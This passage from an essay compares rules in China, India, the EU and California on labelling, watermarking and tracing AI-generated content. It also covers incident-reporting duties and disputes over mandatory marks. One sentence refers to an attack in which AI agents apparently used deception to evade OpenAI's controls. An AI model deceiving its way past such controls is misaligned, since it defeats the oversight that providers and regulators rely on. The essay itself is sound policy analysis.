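Under Article 9 of the measures, a provider may agree to a user's request for output without a visible label, but it must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. This rule is well suited to cases like the councillor's, because anyone who wants a convincing fake has to get rid of the visible label. Someone who crops the label out avoids the logging rule but breaks the ban on removal.

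The recipient's details may well include a real identity, because China's 2022 rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users through a phone number, an identity document or a similar method. The labelling measures are also based on the Cybersecurity Law, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. That law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months.

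Police who have a file with its metadata intact can therefore trace the content number to the provider, and often from there to a named person. That would help the victim of a fake nude picture, but also an official looking for a satirist. But metadata is easily lost, and the measures encourage watermarks without requiring them.

### India

India's amendments to its rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic synthetic images, video and audio, but not text. A service that lets people create such material must label it visibly and embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, as far as technically feasible. The metadata or other mechanism must include a unique identifier for the intermediary's computer resource that made or altered the content. The mark therefore identifies the service, but it doesn't have to give the model's version or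 the user's account. The service may not let anyone remove the mark.

Large social media companies must also ask people whether their uploads are synthetic, and use technical measures to check the answers.

Other parts of the rules deal with identifying the user. Intermediaries must keep registration details for 180 days after an account closes, and supply information within 72 hours of a written order from an authorised government agency. The order must state its purpose but doesn't have to come from a judge. AI services must also warn users that if they break the rules, their identity may be disclosed to a victim in accordance with the law. Someone targeted by a fake picture therefore has a possible way to learn the culprit's name, which neither the Californian act nor Article 50 provides.

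### The four regimes and the six tests

The table applies the six tests drawn from the history of printer dots and camera forensics.

| | California | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark must identify | Provider, system version and output | AI involvement only | Provider and output | The service used |
| Public notice | Published law, public checkers | Published law and code, GDPR notices | Published rules, user agreements | Published rules, regular warnings to users |
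| Legal basis | State law | AI Act, plus a GDPR ground for personal data | Regulations and a mandatory standard | Rules under the IT Act |
| Limited purpose | Strict for checkers, general privacy law otherwise | Yes, under the GDPR | Privacy law, with wide exceptions for the state | Government orders must state a purpose |
| Controlled access | Checkers hide personal information | Text detectors may be limited to experts | Anyone with the file can read the metadata | Agencies and some victims can learn identities |
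| Published error rates | Not required | Measured, but not necessarily published | Not required | Not required |
| Chance to contest | No special procedure | Signed detector results, GDPR rights | No special procedure | Complaint to the intermediary, then an appeal committee |

All four do much better than the printer manufacturers on public notice and legal basis, since anyone can read the rules. None requires companies to publish error rates. The EU code comes closest, because signatories must measure their errors on varied content and test whether attackers can remove or copy their marks. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but the final code doesn't require companies to publish summaries of the results, as WITNESS wanted. Outside researchers noticed when PRNU's performance changed on newer phones. Without published results, they will find it harder to notice such changes in AI detectors.

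The EU code helps people who dispute a result by requiring checkers to supply, on request, a signed record containing a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time. With such records, The Intercept's reporters could have shown which file each check had covered. But someone wrongly accused of using AI to write a letter may be unable to test the letter themselves, because the code's list of experts entitled to use restricted text detectors doesn't include the accused. They would need help from a journalist, a researcher or a civil society group.

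India's complaints procedure covers what an intermediary does with content or an account. It was not designed for disputing a claim that a particular person made a picture.

### Do incident-reporting laws preserve the evidence?

The AI Act's strongest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

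These duties will be of little help in tracing outputs in most of the cases discussed so far, because an ordinary image generator or chatbot will usually not count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the requirements for its main list of high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Their code of practice asks them to keep the documentation for at least five years. But this covers what a company gathers once it knows about an incident, so any relevant prompts it had already deleted would be missing.

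California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep user logs in case an incident occurs.

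Most of its categories also involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The fake picture of the councillor would fall far below that threshold. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but only if their deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Of these rules, China's logging requirement comes closest to what an investigator of an ordinary fake would need. In the EU and the United States, investigators still depend on which records the company chose to keep and on how quickly they ask for them.

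### Should the law require more?

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's act, argues that people increasingly cannot tell human from AI content, and that this worsens disinformation, harassment and fraud. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the law, also argues for protecting the public from deception. These are good reasons to require a mark that identifies AI content and perhaps its provider, but they don't justify identifying the user, because a viewer can learn that a picture is fake without knowing who made it.

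WITNESS wants to make information about the tools, models and edits mandatory, and to protect by default anything that leads back to an individual. It also wants developers of downloadable models to build a mark into them during training, people who fine-tune those models to preserve the mark where possible, and hosting sites to check that it is there. WITNESS argues that without such a rule, people who use these models for disinformation face "zero friction".

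The final code only encourages developers to put watermarks in their models. A binding rule would catch careless users and apps built on a downloaded model, but it would do much less to stop a determined forger, who can alter the weights to remove the watermark or use an older model that has none.

Companies object mainly to being held responsible for what their customers do. TechNet, a technology industry group, told the California committee that the June draft of SB 1000 would expose providers to liability for content that business customers generated without their knowledge, and would make model developers police their licensees. The final law partly addresses the second complaint. Providers have no duty to monitor licensees, but a provider that learns of a violation has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning, and must tell the attorney general if the licensee fails to comply.

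The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that SB 1000 removed a requirement to offer users a visible label, which the group considers the easiest way for people to see where content came from. Becker argued that visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic. This is a real danger while so many AI images carry no mark, but a hidden disclosure helps only people who think to check, or whose platform checks for them.

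A mark can compromise privacy even when it contains no name or account number. Some people with conditions such as motor neurone disease speak through AI voice tools, and Disability Rights California warned that marking their speech as synthetic could misrepresent their own words and reveal that they have a disability. In response, the legislature exempted these tools until 2029 if they are designed mainly as assistive technology. After that, the hidden disclosure must state whether the system is such a tool. This will distinguish a disabled person's voice from a deepfake, but anyone who checks the recording may learn that the speaker probably has a disability.
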